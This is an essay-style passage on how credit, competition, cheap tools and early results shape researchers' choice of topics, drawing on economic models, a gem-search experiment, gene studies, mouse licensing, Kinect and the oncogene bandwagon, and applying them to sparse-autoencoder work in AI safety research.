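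How much harm credit can do depends on how it is divided when several researchers succeed at the same project. In a model by Kleinberg and Oren, each project has an importance, and each researcher who tries it has some probability of success. Those who succeed share credit equal to the project's importance. Letting researchers choose their own projects may not produce the best possible result, but it always achieves at least half of it, according to *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student report by Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) that extends the model.

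An example with ten researchers, each certain to succeed, comes close to that limit. One project is worth 10 and nine others are worth 1 each. If all ten researchers choose the big project, each gets credit of 1, and nobody gains by switching. The community gets 10, but it would have gotten 19 with one person on each project. Sharing credit keeps the loss from being larger because it makes a project less attractive as more researchers join.

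Carmon and colleagues doubt that credit works this way. They argue that two groups that publish nearly the same result at about the same time do not each get half the recognition. They therefore also examined a rule that gives everyone who succeeds full credit. If there are again ten researchers certain to succeed, with nine projects worth 1 and one worth 1.01, all ten choose the last one, and the community gets 1.01 when it could have had 10.01. With a hundred researchers and a hundred projects, the loss is about a hundredfold. When credit does not shrink as a topic fills, nothing stops researchers from all choosing whichever topic has a slight advantage, which could easily come from convenience.

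Real credit seems to lie between the two rules. Bryan and Williams describe work by Hill and Stein on structural biology, where teams often race to determine the same structure. Teams that lost a race received about 20% fewer citations than the winners, which is much closer to full credit than to an equal share, but scientists in the field estimated the loss at 59%. An exaggerated fear of being beaten may do some good. When Carmon and colleagues added a penalty for being beaten to Kleinberg and Oren's model, the results improved by over 10% in simulations with 50 equally able researchers and 100 projects.

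A funder could try to correct the imbalance by giving extra credit for neglected topics. Kleinberg and Oren showed that credit out of proportion to a project's importance can lead self-interested researchers to divide themselves among projects in the best way. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) describes earlier findings that seemingly unfair credit, such as extra recognition for people who are already famous, can help spread scientists efficiently, but also that in many ordinary cases no adjustment of credit is enough.

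### Races to the quick project

Researchers also choose projects within a topic, and they may prefer quick projects to valuable ones. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue that firms choose badly because they race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and because they take on difficult work when they can keep more of its value. To correct this, a policy has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward only the inventions that firms did make, so they may not improve the choice of projects. According to an earlier abstract quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they can leave society worse off than having no policy.

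Bryan and Lemus instead assume that doubling the researchers on a project doubles the rate of discovery, and that switching projects is free. The best plan is then to put everyone on one project at a time, so a crowded topic is a problem only if it is the wrong topic. Hopenhayn and Squintani accept that the overcrowding in their own model may not arise in this setting. Whether crowding is itself a problem in AI safety therefore depends largely on whether extra researchers on a topic mostly duplicate one another's work, which the theory cannot settle.

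The model in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) comes closest to the case of cheap tools, because a lower entry cost brings in new competitors. In the paper's example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6, but whichever is invented second loses half its value. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first gives 6 + 5 = 11, so the vaccine should come first.

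Suppose also that the drug takes half as long on average and that nobody minds waiting. If there are two firms and both start with the vaccine, each expects 6.5, and a firm that switched to the drug would expect only 6.2. If there are four firms and all start with the vaccine, each expects 3.25, and a firm that switched to the drug would expect 3.35. Each firm now has only a one-in-four chance of making the second invention, so it cares more about making the first. By adding firms, cheaper entry has turned them towards the less valuable project, although neither project changed.

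Bryan and colleagues fitted the model to the first half of 2020, when hundreds of firms began work on Covid-19. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the best plan. Most of that gap disappears when they assume that firms earn the full social value of their inventions, which suggests that, at least in this case, the mismatch between rewards and social value did far more harm than the race to be first.

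The parallel with safety research is loose. Labeling a few features in a released dictionary takes much less time than carefully testing whether those features matter, and a researcher with many rivals has reason to publish the quick paper first. But the vaccine loses value because the drug treats the same disease, while a quick interpretability paper does little to reduce the value of a slow one unless readers treat it as answering the same question. All these models assume that researchers know what each project is worth, unlike models of search with partial information.

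### Why relative cost matters

In the two-topic model, A drew people from B because its entry cost fell below B's. If B's entry cost also falls by 1, the two reductions cancel and the newcomers return to a split of 20 and 80, where they again produce 223.6. Everyone still saves effort, but convenience no longer gives anyone a reason to choose one topic over the other.

The savings need not even be equal. Suppose both topics started with an entry cost of 2 and the tools cut A's to 1. If coding agents then cut the cost of any research by nine-tenths, A's entry cost would fall to 0.1 and B's to 0.2. The difference would shrink from 1 to 0.1, and the newcomers would split about 22 to 78. Someone who worries about crowding could therefore build tools for the neglected topics and leave the popular tools alone.

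This would not correct the distortion that arises when credit follows papers, because the reward itself causes that distortion. It could also make races worse. Bryan and colleagues find that a uniform fall in costs does not change which projects researchers choose if the number of competitors stays the same. But if cheaper research attracts many more competitors, each has a stronger reason to do the quick project first, and this would now apply to every topic. Cheaper entry to B may also fail to bring back people who have already chosen A, since they have already incurred A's entry cost and would still have to incur B's.

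## A laboratory experiment and a gene study on narrowed search

Real researchers, unlike those in the models above, learn what a topic is worth partly from one another's results, and an early success on one topic can discourage people from trying the others. This is a form of the *streetlight effect*, named after a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. *Human genes* (Dunham, 2018) dates versions of the joke to at least the 1920s.

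*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2025) uses a model, a laboratory experiment and a study of genetics to show that accurate information about one project can leave a group worse off than no information at all. This is a narrower meaning of "streetlighting" than the one used by forum critics of interpretability, who apply the word to almost any preference for easy problems.

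### Why a fairly good project can stop the search

In the model, people choose among projects over two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff. Everyone knows how common each payoff is, but not which projects have it. People choose in turn and can see earlier choices, but they learn the payoffs only at the end of the period. In the second period, they can return to any project that someone has tried, or try a new one. If several people choose the same project, each receives its full payoff.

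Suppose there are five people and five projects, and the payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An unknown project is then worth 3 on average. With no information, all five projects look the same, so it costs nothing to try one that nobody else has chosen, and its payoff will be useful to know later. The group therefore tries all five. Each person gets 3 on average in the first period and the best of the five payoffs in the second. The chance that at least one project pays 10 is

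1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672,

and the chance that the best one pays 5 is 0.8⁵ − 0.6⁵ = 0.250. The second period is therefore worth 6.72 + 1.25 = 7.97, and the total is 10.97 per person.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project pays 5. An unknown project pays 3 on average, so anyone who tries one in the first period gives up an average of 2. They also have a 0.2 chance of finding a project that pays 10, which would add 5 in the second period, for an average gain of 1. Because this gain is smaller than the loss, all five people choose the known project in both periods and get 10 each. The chance that anyone finds the best kind of project falls from 67% to zero.

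Searching would have benefited the group, because everyone can use a discovery. If one person had explored, that person would have averaged 9 and the other four 11 each, for a total of 53 instead of 50. But the explorer bears the whole loss from searching and gets only a fifth of the benefit.

Comparing 10.97 with 10 slightly understates the harm because a group with a medium project among its five is luckier than average. A fairer comparison is with a group that has the same project but doesn't know it.

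| Payoff of one of the five projects | Average per person if nobody knows it | Average per person if everyone knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.70 | 10.30 |
| 5 | 11.35 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 14.40 | 20.00 |

Information is harmful only when it reveals the payoff of a medium project. Learning the payoff of a project picked at random would raise the group's average from 10.97 to 12.18. But random information can still be harmful when medium projects are common. In an earlier draft, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2022) give an example with ten projects, seven of them medium, in which random information lowers the average payoff by 2.2, or about 11%.

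The effect also requires the medium payoff to fall within a fairly narrow range, between 4 and about 5.6 with the odds above. Below 4, somebody finds it worthwhile to explore, and above about 5.6 the group does better with the sure thing than it would have with no information.

### Five mountains

In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran this game online with 180 people, recruited mainly from students in Vienna. The main version had 120 players. Each played 20 rounds in groups of five and received money for one round picked at random. The screen showed five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, with the same odds as in the example above. In some rounds the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11.

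In rounds that contained a diamond, every group without information found one, while groups that could see a ruby from the start found one 46% of the time. The estimated drop was 56 percentage points after adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs. Seeing a ruby also lowered group earnings by about 5%. These groups earned about €4.80 more in the first period, because they had a safe choice, but about €8 less in the second. Seeing a topaz made no detectable difference.

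Players explored more than the model predicts. In the model, nobody leaves a visible ruby, but groups that could see one still tried 45% of the unknown mountains, compared with 83% for groups without information. Cautious players were more likely to stay with the ruby. Practice made no difference, so confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain the result. The result also agrees with an earlier run with 200 students in Toronto, in which Hoelzemann and colleagues found a drop of 48 percentage points.

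The 5% loss is small compared with the fall in discoveries because a ruby is worth more than half as much as a diamond and the game ends after two periods. A group that could use a diamond for twenty periods would lose far more by missing it, but its members would also have more reason to search for it.

Competition weakened the effect. In one variant, only the first three people on a mountain were paid, so latecomers had a reason to go elsewhere. Seeing a ruby then reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, although this estimate is uncertain because there were only 120 rounds. Seeing a ruby also no longer had a clear effect on earnings. When only the first person on each mountain was paid, the effect disappeared, which was almost inevitable because five people who each need their own mountain will explore all five.

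In this game, rivals make the known project less rewarding, so people leave it. Rivalry had the opposite effect in the vaccine example, where firms hurried to be first and extra competitors pushed them towards the quick project.

### Genes that humans share with mice

Humans have more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins. Someone looking for the cause of a disease can study a gene that already has some evidence for it or try a new one. For Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, a 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1. Researchers followed that lead and didn't find the true cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause by 1991.

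To see whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They classed links with scores in the bottom 60% as low, the next 30% as medium, and the top 10% as high, or breakthroughs. They grouped diseases by the best link researchers had found by 2000 and followed them to 2019.

The paper's introduction reports that, among 3,864 diseases, those with a medium link by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only low links, and the breakthrough took 2.8 years longer on average. The main tables start from 5,519 diseases and show smaller effects. The introduction's figures match a check that includes only diseases with more than 25 papers.

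| Diseases included | Number analysed | Change in chance of a breakthrough | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 papers | 5,641 | −4 points (not statistically significant) | 0.9 years |
| At least 10 papers (main tables) | 4,760 | −10.5 points | 1.7 years |
| More than 15 papers | 4,149 | −12 points | 2.1 years |
| More than 25 papers | 3,355 | −16 points | 2.8 years |

The direction is the same throughout, but the size depends heavily on which diseases count.

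A medium link could also go with fewer breakthroughs because some diseases may have no high-value gene to find. The researchers therefore looked for an *instrument*, something that makes an early medium link more likely but affects later breakthroughs in no other way. They based it on human genes that have a counterpart in laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to study them first. If many of the mouse-shared genes linked to a disease are medium, scientists are likely to find a medium one early. For Tangier disease, 7 of 27 such genes are medium, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

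The instrument predicts early findings well. When the medium share is 10 percentage points higher, the chance that the best early link is medium rises by about 7 points. Using only this variation, the researchers estimate that an early medium link lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 16 years. These figures are far too large for the streetlight effect alone to explain, because the comparison group here includes diseases that already had their breakthrough by 2000. The instrument may also fail its second requirement. A disease with many medium genes among those it shares with mice may have fewer high genes, and breakthroughs would then be rarer however widely people searched.

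Another difficulty is that DisGeNET's scores give extra points for evidence from mice or rats and for the number of papers, so a gene can score higher because it is convenient to study. The main analysis uses scores that include evidence up to 2020. With scores from 2015, the effect shrinks to 5 points and 0.9 years. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay is 0.7 years and not statistically significant.

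The study provides fairly strong evidence that a decent early result narrows the search, and weaker evidence that the narrowing led to missed breakthroughs. After the first medium link for a disease, the number of new genes per paper fell by 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The number also fell for diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where researchers had good reason to think that a better gene existed.

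The finding about mice may be the most useful one for the question of cheap tools. Human genes with a mouse counterpart appeared in the literature 2.6 years earlier than others, and researchers were about 27% more likely to have studied them before 2000. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern with different methods. They predicted the year of the first paper on each human gene from the gene's physical and biological properties. The correlation with the true year was 0.48, rising to 0.71 when they added the year in which researchers first reported on related genes in laboratory organisms.

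Early attention also lasted. Genes known by 1991 make up 16% of all genes but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The importance of these genes explains part of the imbalance. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show genetic signs of importance, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes.

*Omics* experiments, which measure thousands of genes at once, often pick out little-studied ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that scientists tend to drop these genes when they summarise and write up the results. If so, cheaper experiments alone won't draw a field's attention to more topics.

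The gene data are weak evidence about the effect of competition, and the laboratory result is stronger. Among diseases with few researchers, an early medium link made a breakthrough 17 percentage points less likely. Among those with many, the estimated drop was 4 points, which Hoelzemann and colleagues take as a sign that competition offsets the effect. But that estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be a drop of more than 30 points or a rise of more than 20. The estimated delays were also almost equal in the two groups, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

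### Is a released dictionary a streetlight?

A released dictionary resembles the known project in the model only if researchers know that working with it is moderately valuable and can freely use what others discover elsewhere. The second condition is fairly realistic, because researchers who stay with SAEs can read about a better method and adopt it later without having searched for it themselves.

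Failures are harder to see because people often don't publish them, and this could encourage exploration. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) analyses a game in which players see what others try but not how it turns out. They experiment more than they would if results were public, partly because a player can hide a lack of success and so keep others searching.

The assumption that researchers know the attractive project's value is less realistic. Researchers can't learn from a newly published dictionary how much the resulting work will improve safety, and dropping the assumption changes the model's result. Suppose the attractive project in the five-person example is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, rather than always 5. All five people still start with it. If it turns out to be worth 10 they stay, and if it is worth 0 they try something unknown, worth 3 on average.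 Each person now expects 5 at first and 5 + 1.5 afterward, for a total of 11.5, which is more than the 10.97 they would get with no information. Rushing to one project therefore helps people learn its value, provided that they leave when the results are bad.

The model also leaves out a dictionary's main effect, which is to reduce the effort one kind of work takes. Including effort makes the streetlight effect easier to produce. If trying any unknown project takes extra effort equivalent to 1, everyone stays with a known project once it is worth more than 3, where before it had to be worth more than 4. A fairly poor topic can then stop people from exploring. But as in the two-topic model, the saved effort is also valuable, and the group may be better off overall.

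The model also does not allow for new people joining, since the same five people play throughout. It therefore applies to a dictionary only to the extent that the dictionary diverts people who would have joined the field anyway.

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that funders pay for "floodlights", broad maps such as the Human Genome Project that don't favour any single lead. Within interpretability, a suite of dictionaries covering every layer of several models looks more like a floodlight than a street lamp, since it gives researchers thousands of features without singling any out. But it still helps only one topic in safety research.

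Finally, projects in the model never improve, but methods can. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, describe a two-week programming contest on a problem in computational biology. They randomly assigned 733 people to groups. In one group, contestants could see and reuse one another's solutions as soon as someone submitted them. In another, solutions stayed hidden until the end. The group that shared solutions tried 19 approaches, compared with 27 in the other group, and submitted 99 solutions, compared with 319. But its best solution scored 100, compared with 71 for the other group, because people kept improving the approaches that worked.

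There was only one group of each kind, so luck may have played a part, and Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting sharing to win in general. However, a third group, which worked under a mixture of the two rules, fell in between, with 25 approaches and a top score of 83. Narrow search can work well when the popular approach still has a lot of room for improvement. It wastes effort when the approach has little potential, as APOA1 did for Tangier disease, and researchers usually can't tell which is true until they have worked on the approach for a while.

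## Other sciences in which a research tool suddenly became cheap

In the gene study, some genes had always been easier to study than others. The effect of a cheap tool is clearer when the tool becomes cheap on a known date and similar tools do not, because economists can then compare the two groups before and after that date. Some laboratory mice became cheaper in this way in the late 1990s, as did motion sensing, the tracking of moving people and objects by computer, in 2010. In both cases, newcomers arrived and the work became more varied. But in cancer research in the 1980s, a cheap set of tools seems to have pulled much of the field in one direction.

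### Mice under licence

By the 1990s biologists could engineer mice to carry or lack a chosen gene, but the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of the techniques. One, Onco, inserts a gene that makes the mouse prone to cancer, and the other, Cre-lox, turns off a gene in a particular tissue. A university that wanted such a mouse was supposed to sign a licence that required yearly reports to DuPont, restricted sharing among colleagues and gave DuPont a claim on revenue from later products. Very few signed, and making a mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

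The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, then negotiated two agreements with DuPont, for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice a year later. Academic researchers could now order both kinds from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, under a simple, royalty-free licence.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared Cre-lox and Onco mice with two kinds that had been easy to get throughout. One kind was knock-out mice, which lack a chosen gene and were covered by a patent that the university holding it never enforced. The other kind had natural mutations. The economists counted citations through 2006 to the article that first described each mouse, since biologists who use a mouse usually cite that article. The sample contains 2,171 mice described between 1987 and 1998, of which only 28 are Cre-lox and 102 are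 Onco.

Once enough time had passed for the agreements to affect publications, articles on the affected mice received 30% more citations a year than expected from the comparison. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for Onco mice (27%), which makes sense because the Jackson Laboratory had already been distributing Onco mice in defiance of DuPont. Citations from the most prestigious journals rose by 41%, so the additional research was not obviously worse than the rest.

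Murray and colleagues also sorted the citing papers by whether their senior author, institution, keywords and journal had appeared in earlier papers citing the same mouse.

| Citations counted by | Change among those new to the mouse | Change among those seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not statistically significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Keyword | +26% | −7% (not statistically significant) |
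| Journal | +38% | +20% |

The keywords are the best evidence that the work itself became more varied. An indexing service assigns them, so authors can't choose them to make a paper look original. An article normally attracts fewer new keywords each year. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows this decline for mouse articles from 1992 to 1994, and a rise for the Cre-lox and Onco articles after access improved.

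The evidence that newcomers account for most of the increase is weaker. In a stricter test, the economists gave the affected articles their own time trend. Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, reports that total citations still rose, by about 15% at first and a further 5% a year. Citations by new senior authors initially rose 12% and those by earlier ones 3%, but neither rise was statistically significant, and both then grew by about 5% a year.

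A "new" author is also only new to that mouse. Some may have come from outside mouse genetics, and others may have switched from a knock-out mouse. The affected mice received roughly 1,700 citations a year in total and the others about 41,000, so even if a 30% increase for the first group came entirely from switching, it would lower the second group's total by only a little over 1%, which would be hard to detect. The study is therefore good evidence that easier access attracts users, but it can't show how many were new to the field and how many switched from other mice.

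The agreements also changed the kind of work people did. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and citations to them rose by 120% in basic research journals but did not change in applied journals. For Onco mice, the main obstacle had been the legal risk of developing a product, and citations rose by 57% in applied journals but did not change significantly in basic ones. In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. The concern that it would had been one argument for letting patent owners charge for the mice.

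### A games accessory in the laboratory

Motion-sensing researchers used to write their own software to work out depth and movement from camera images. Cameras that recorded depth cost $10,000 to $20,000 and still needed a lot of custom software. On 4 November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people play video games by moving their bodies. A company that sold electronics kits offered a prize for free software to connect it to other devices, and a Spanish student won it a week later. From then on, a novice could get usable three-dimensional data without specialist programming.

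Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, followed researchers from 2007 to 2014 through a database of computing and engineering papers. They studied 12,549 people who had published on motion sensing before Kinect's launch and 9,590 who did so only afterwards. They matched each group with other researchers with similar records before the launch, including the number of papers, co-authors and subjects. To measure the variety of each person's work, they counted the topics on which that person published, using a program that sorts each year's abstracts into about 50 topics by which words tend to occur together.

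The researchers who took up motion sensing after Kinect went from an average of 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, a 57% increase, while their matched counterparts fell 6%, from 1.09 to 1.02. The newcomers' output therefore rose by about two-thirds relative to the comparison group. Adjusting for career stage as well gives an estimate of 65%.

| Change relative to matched researchers | Already worked on motion sensing | Took it up after Kinect | Took it up after Kinect, other papers only |
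|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Papers weighted by citations | +9% | +71% | +39% |
| Different topics per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New co-authors per year | +5% | +59% | +30% |

The newcomers' figures are probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis counted researchers as newcomers only if they published on motion sensing after the launch, so some of the increase follows from the definition. The last column leaves out their motion-sensing papers, but this removes only part of the problem. If every paper had a 5% chance of involving motion sensing, someone who wrote ten papers after 2010 would have a 40% chance of joining the group, and someone who wrote one would have a 5% chance. The group would therefore be unusually productive even if Kinect had helped nobody. The 9% for people who already worked on the topic is more reliable, since their membership depended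 only on what they had published before the launch.

With that caution, the last column shows no sign that Kinect pulled the newcomers away from their earlier subjects. If it had, they should have published fewer other papers than the comparison group. One researcher who had worked on sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants, which looks more like an extension of the old subject than a departure from it.

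Kinect also led some experts away from their speciality. Researchers whose earlier papers had all been on motion sensing increased their number of topics by about 16%, compared with 5% for the whole group of experienced researchers. One of them adapted computer-vision techniques to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. A tool that makes a topic easy for beginners can therefore free experienced people to leave it, which a count of newcomers would not show. However, Kinect's launch was widely publicised, and the publicity may have caused some of these changes.

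### Doable problems in cancer research

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Fujimura (1988) asked why so many cancer researchers had taken up the same approach within a few years. She interviewed scientists, research administrators and funders, observed work in university and company laboratories, and read journals, manuals and supply catalogues. Her material runs through 1986.

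The approach combined the oncogene theory with recombinant DNA techniques. According to the theory, cancer arises when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. The techniques let biologists copy genes, read their sequences and move them between organisms. Fujimura calls the combination a *standardized package* because laboratories with very different backgrounds could adopt it with little adjustment.

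The techniques had once required a lot of skill and judgement, but by the early 1980s a laboratory could follow the recipes in a published manual, order enzymes by post and buy a machine that made short pieces of DNA. Oncogene researchers also gave away their *probes*, pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory had a technician working full-time on probes for two oncogenes, until it passed the stock to a non-profit collection that charged only for maintenance and shipping.

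The theory gave researchers questions to investigate with the tools. For Fujimura, a problem is *doable* when scientists can investigate it with available techniques, their laboratory has or can easily get the necessary resources, and the result will satisfy an important audience, such as a funder. At the end of 1983 a researcher described the work to Fujimura as three steps: identify a protein that helps to turn normal cells into cancer cells, copy its gene, and sequence the gene. The researcher conceded that this "may not solve the cancer problem", but said there was always money for sequencing.

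Quick feedback mattered a great deal to early-career scientists. A senior scientist told Fujimura that new professors need preliminary data to win a grant, so they choose something quick and add a little to a popular topic instead of attempting a difficult, fundamental problem. Most oncogene researchers published between two and fifteen articles a year. One graduate student switched from immunology to studying an oncogene after a professor pointed out where the funding was; the student reasoned that they could always change later. This is a clear example of diversion, which the mouse and Kinect studies could look for only in averages.

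NIH funding for oncogene research grew from $5.5 million for 54 projects in 1983 to $103.2 million for 648 projects in 1987. Relabelling may account for some of this growth, since the NIH had no oncogene category before 1983 and applicants had good reason to use a word that attracted money. But funding for a broader category, genetic manipulation in cancer research, also grew, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

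Some other work shrank. Vincent DeVita, director of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most of the NIH's cancer research, said in 1983 that something would have to be cut because the budget was unlikely to grow. Chemotherapy research had already fallen by about 30% in six years, which DeVita attributed to scientific reasons. Oncogene projects can't explain much of that cut, because they still received so little money in 1983. The wider turn to molecular genetics may have contributed, since the institute spent $198 million on the field in 1984, about a sixth of its budget.

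Cheap tools were not the only attraction. Researchers who studied tumour viruses had lost support after a highly critical review in 1974 and needed a new direction. DeVita found that members of Congress paid attention to oncogenes but would fall asleep during an explanation of molecular genetics. Fujimura argues that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others had. Fujimura had no comparison group in which the theory was equally attractive but the tools stayed expensive, so the fieldwork shows how convenience affected people's choices but not how much of the growth it caused.

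### How researchers can broaden while their field narrows

The mouse and Kinect studies found more variety after a tool became cheap, while Fujimura found a field converging on one approach. Murray and colleagues measured the variety of work that used a given mouse, and Furman and Teodoridis measured the variety of each person's output. Both kinds of variety can increase while the field as a whole converges on one approach, so the findings are compatible.

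Suppose a field has ten topics, with ten researchers on each, and nobody works on more than one. A new tool makes the first topic cheap to study, and the 90 researchers on the other topics move half of their work to it. Each of them now publishes on two topics instead of one, and the first topic has researchers from ten specialities instead of one. But the first topic's share of all research rises from 10% to 55%, and every other topic loses half of its work.

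One of Furman and Teodoridis's measures makes the contrast exact. It equals

1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + …),

where each s is the share of work in one category, so it is zero when all the work is in the same category and rises as the work spreads out. In the example, each of the 90 researchers goes from 0 to 0.29, while the field as a whole drops from 0.68 to 0.43.

Furman and Teodoridis suggest that automating tools can lead to wider exploration of research ideas. Their results support this for individual researchers but don't establish it for a field. Their counts of first-time authors suggest some concentration. For every 1,000 people who entered the database with papers on other subjects, 10 entered with a paper on motion sensing in 2010 and 25 in 2014. Motion sensing was still a small part of the field, so the shift narrowed the field only slightly.

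The mouse agreements may even have spread researchers more evenly. Across the years before and after the agreements, Cre-lox articles averaged 15 citations a year and Onco articles 12, compared with 21 for articles on knock-out mice. Researchers who switched from knock-out mice were therefore leaving a more crowded area. Easier access to a tool can reduce crowding if the tool was neglected, though it can increase crowding if the tool was already popular.

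The cases probably also differ in whether the tools came with a research question. Kinect and the mice did not, so people used them to study whatever they already cared about. The oncogene package came with a theory about which genes to study and how to interpret the results, and funders then paid for exactly those studies. People who adopted these tools therefore had good reason to adopt the questions too.

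### Was the oncogene surge a mistake?

Later treatments suggest that the theory deserved a lot of attention. In 1998 US regulators approved trastuzumab for breast cancers with extra copies of HER2, an oncogene. In 2001 they approved imatinib for a leukaemia caused by another oncogene, BCR-ABL. That leukaemia had usually been fatal, but with imatinib most patients live for many years. Drugs for other oncogenes took much longer. Researchers had found mutated KRAS in human tumours by the early 1980s, but regulators did not approve a drug aimed at it until 2021.

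These drugs don't show that 648 projects was the right number. That depends, as with Kitcher's chemists, on how much the last hundred projects added and whether another hundred on a neglected approach would have added more. Immunology is the obvious candidate for the neglected approach. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York, shifted from immunology to molecular biology during the 1980s, and Fujimura's graduate student made the same move. The first drug that releases natural brakes on the immune system reached the market only in 2011. Such drugs are now standard treatment for many cancers, and they might have arrived sooner if there had been more immunologists in the 1980s.

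In 1987 and 1992, however, biologists used recombinant DNA techniques to find the genes for the two receptors that the first such drugs block. The tools helped the neglected approach even though the theory had drawn people away from it. Crowding does less harm when skills transfer in this way, because a student who learns them on a popular topic can later use them on another.

The oncogene theory owed a lot to the earlier Virus Cancer Program, which many scientists had considered a mistake. The government spent almost $1 billion on the program, on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. It led to few direct benefits for patients, but research on tumour viruses helped reveal the normal genes that can become oncogenes. DeVita, who admitted he was biased, argued that this knowledge alone justified the whole national cancer programme.

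I can't draw a general rule from one success, but I think this case weakens a tempting argument about AI safety.

Many people joined oncogene research for quick results and good jobs, and the topic turned out to be valuable anyway. So when newcomers choose a topic for convenience, their arrival is little evidence for or against its promise. In 1987 the drugs were still more than ten years away, so nobody could have used them to decide how many people the topic needed.

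### Sparse autoencoders as a package

SAEs and the tools around them resemble Fujimura's package in most of its parts.

| Part of the package | Oncogene research | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Changes in certain normal genes explain many cancers | Many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations |
| Techniques | Copying, sequencing and transferring genes | Training SAEs, inspecting features and steering |
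| Ready-made materials | Probes and enzymes by post | Released dictionaries |
| Instructions | Laboratory manuals | Tutorials and Colab notebooks |
| Shared reference | Databases of DNA sequences | Neuronpedia |
| Suggested problems | Review articles that proposed experiments | Nanda's list of 200 open problems |
| Typical first project | Identify a protein, copy its gene, sequence it | Find a feature, read the texts that activate it, steer with it |

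Released dictionaries most closely resemble probes. Both let the recipient skip the hardest step, and both rest on an assumption that the recipient may never examine. Researchers who ordered a probe for a gene accepted, at least for the experiment, that the gene might play a part in cancer, and those who download a dictionary accept that its features are useful units for explaining a model.

The comparison is weaker for checking results. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of sequencing DNA, described giving the method to a student with no experience of it. In seven months the student read about 1,000 bases, the letters of the genetic code, from one strand of the DNA and confirmed them by reading the other. The sequence was correct. Researchers have no equivalent second reading to check a feature's label against. They can steer with the feature and see whether the model's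 behaviour changes as expected, much as biologists could transfer a suspected oncogene into cells and see whether the cells became cancerous. But a striking reply from the model does not prove that the label is right.

Results about genes also last longer than results about a particular model. A human gene is essentially the same in every laboratory, so a sequence from 1983 is still useful. A dictionary and its labels fit only one model, so work on an old model keeps its value only if we learn something general from it.

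Oncogene research let cancer researchers test explanations at a level they previously could not. By contrast, newcomers who chose SAEs had cheap, close substitutes from the start in probes and steering vectors, so the case for choosing SAEs depends more on how they compare with those baselines.

Oncogene researchers also needed grants, so funders could speed up the surge or slow it down. A newcomer to SAEs can start with a free Colab account and nobody's approval, which should make entry faster. Leaving should also be easier, because someone with a laptop loses mainly the time spent learning, whereas a laboratory that had hired molecular biologists and bought their equipment had strong reasons to stay with the approach. The snowball effect that Fujimura describes should therefore be weaker for SAEs, unless jobs, mentors and reputations discourage people from leaving as much as equipment did.

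## Counts of papers, people and models in safety research

Fujimura could track the oncogene surge through the NIH's grant records. No single funder keeps such records for AI safety, so counts of the people working on SAEs have to come from lists that a few researchers compile by hand. In these lists, interpretability makes up roughly a fifth to a quarter of technical safety research, and work on SAEs about 6%.

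### Papers by topic

The longest list is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It sorts papers and forum posts from the year to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas, groups of work with similar methods or aims. The compilers searched the preprint server arXiv for terms such as "AI safety" and went through two online forums and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. They used a language model for a first sort and made the final selection by hand. The review's website gives the number of entries for each agenda, on pages such as *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* and *Evals* (2025), and these numbers add up to 772.

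| Area | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, controlling and monitoring models, mostly from the outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AIs, and whose values AI should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to do safety work | 25 | 3% |
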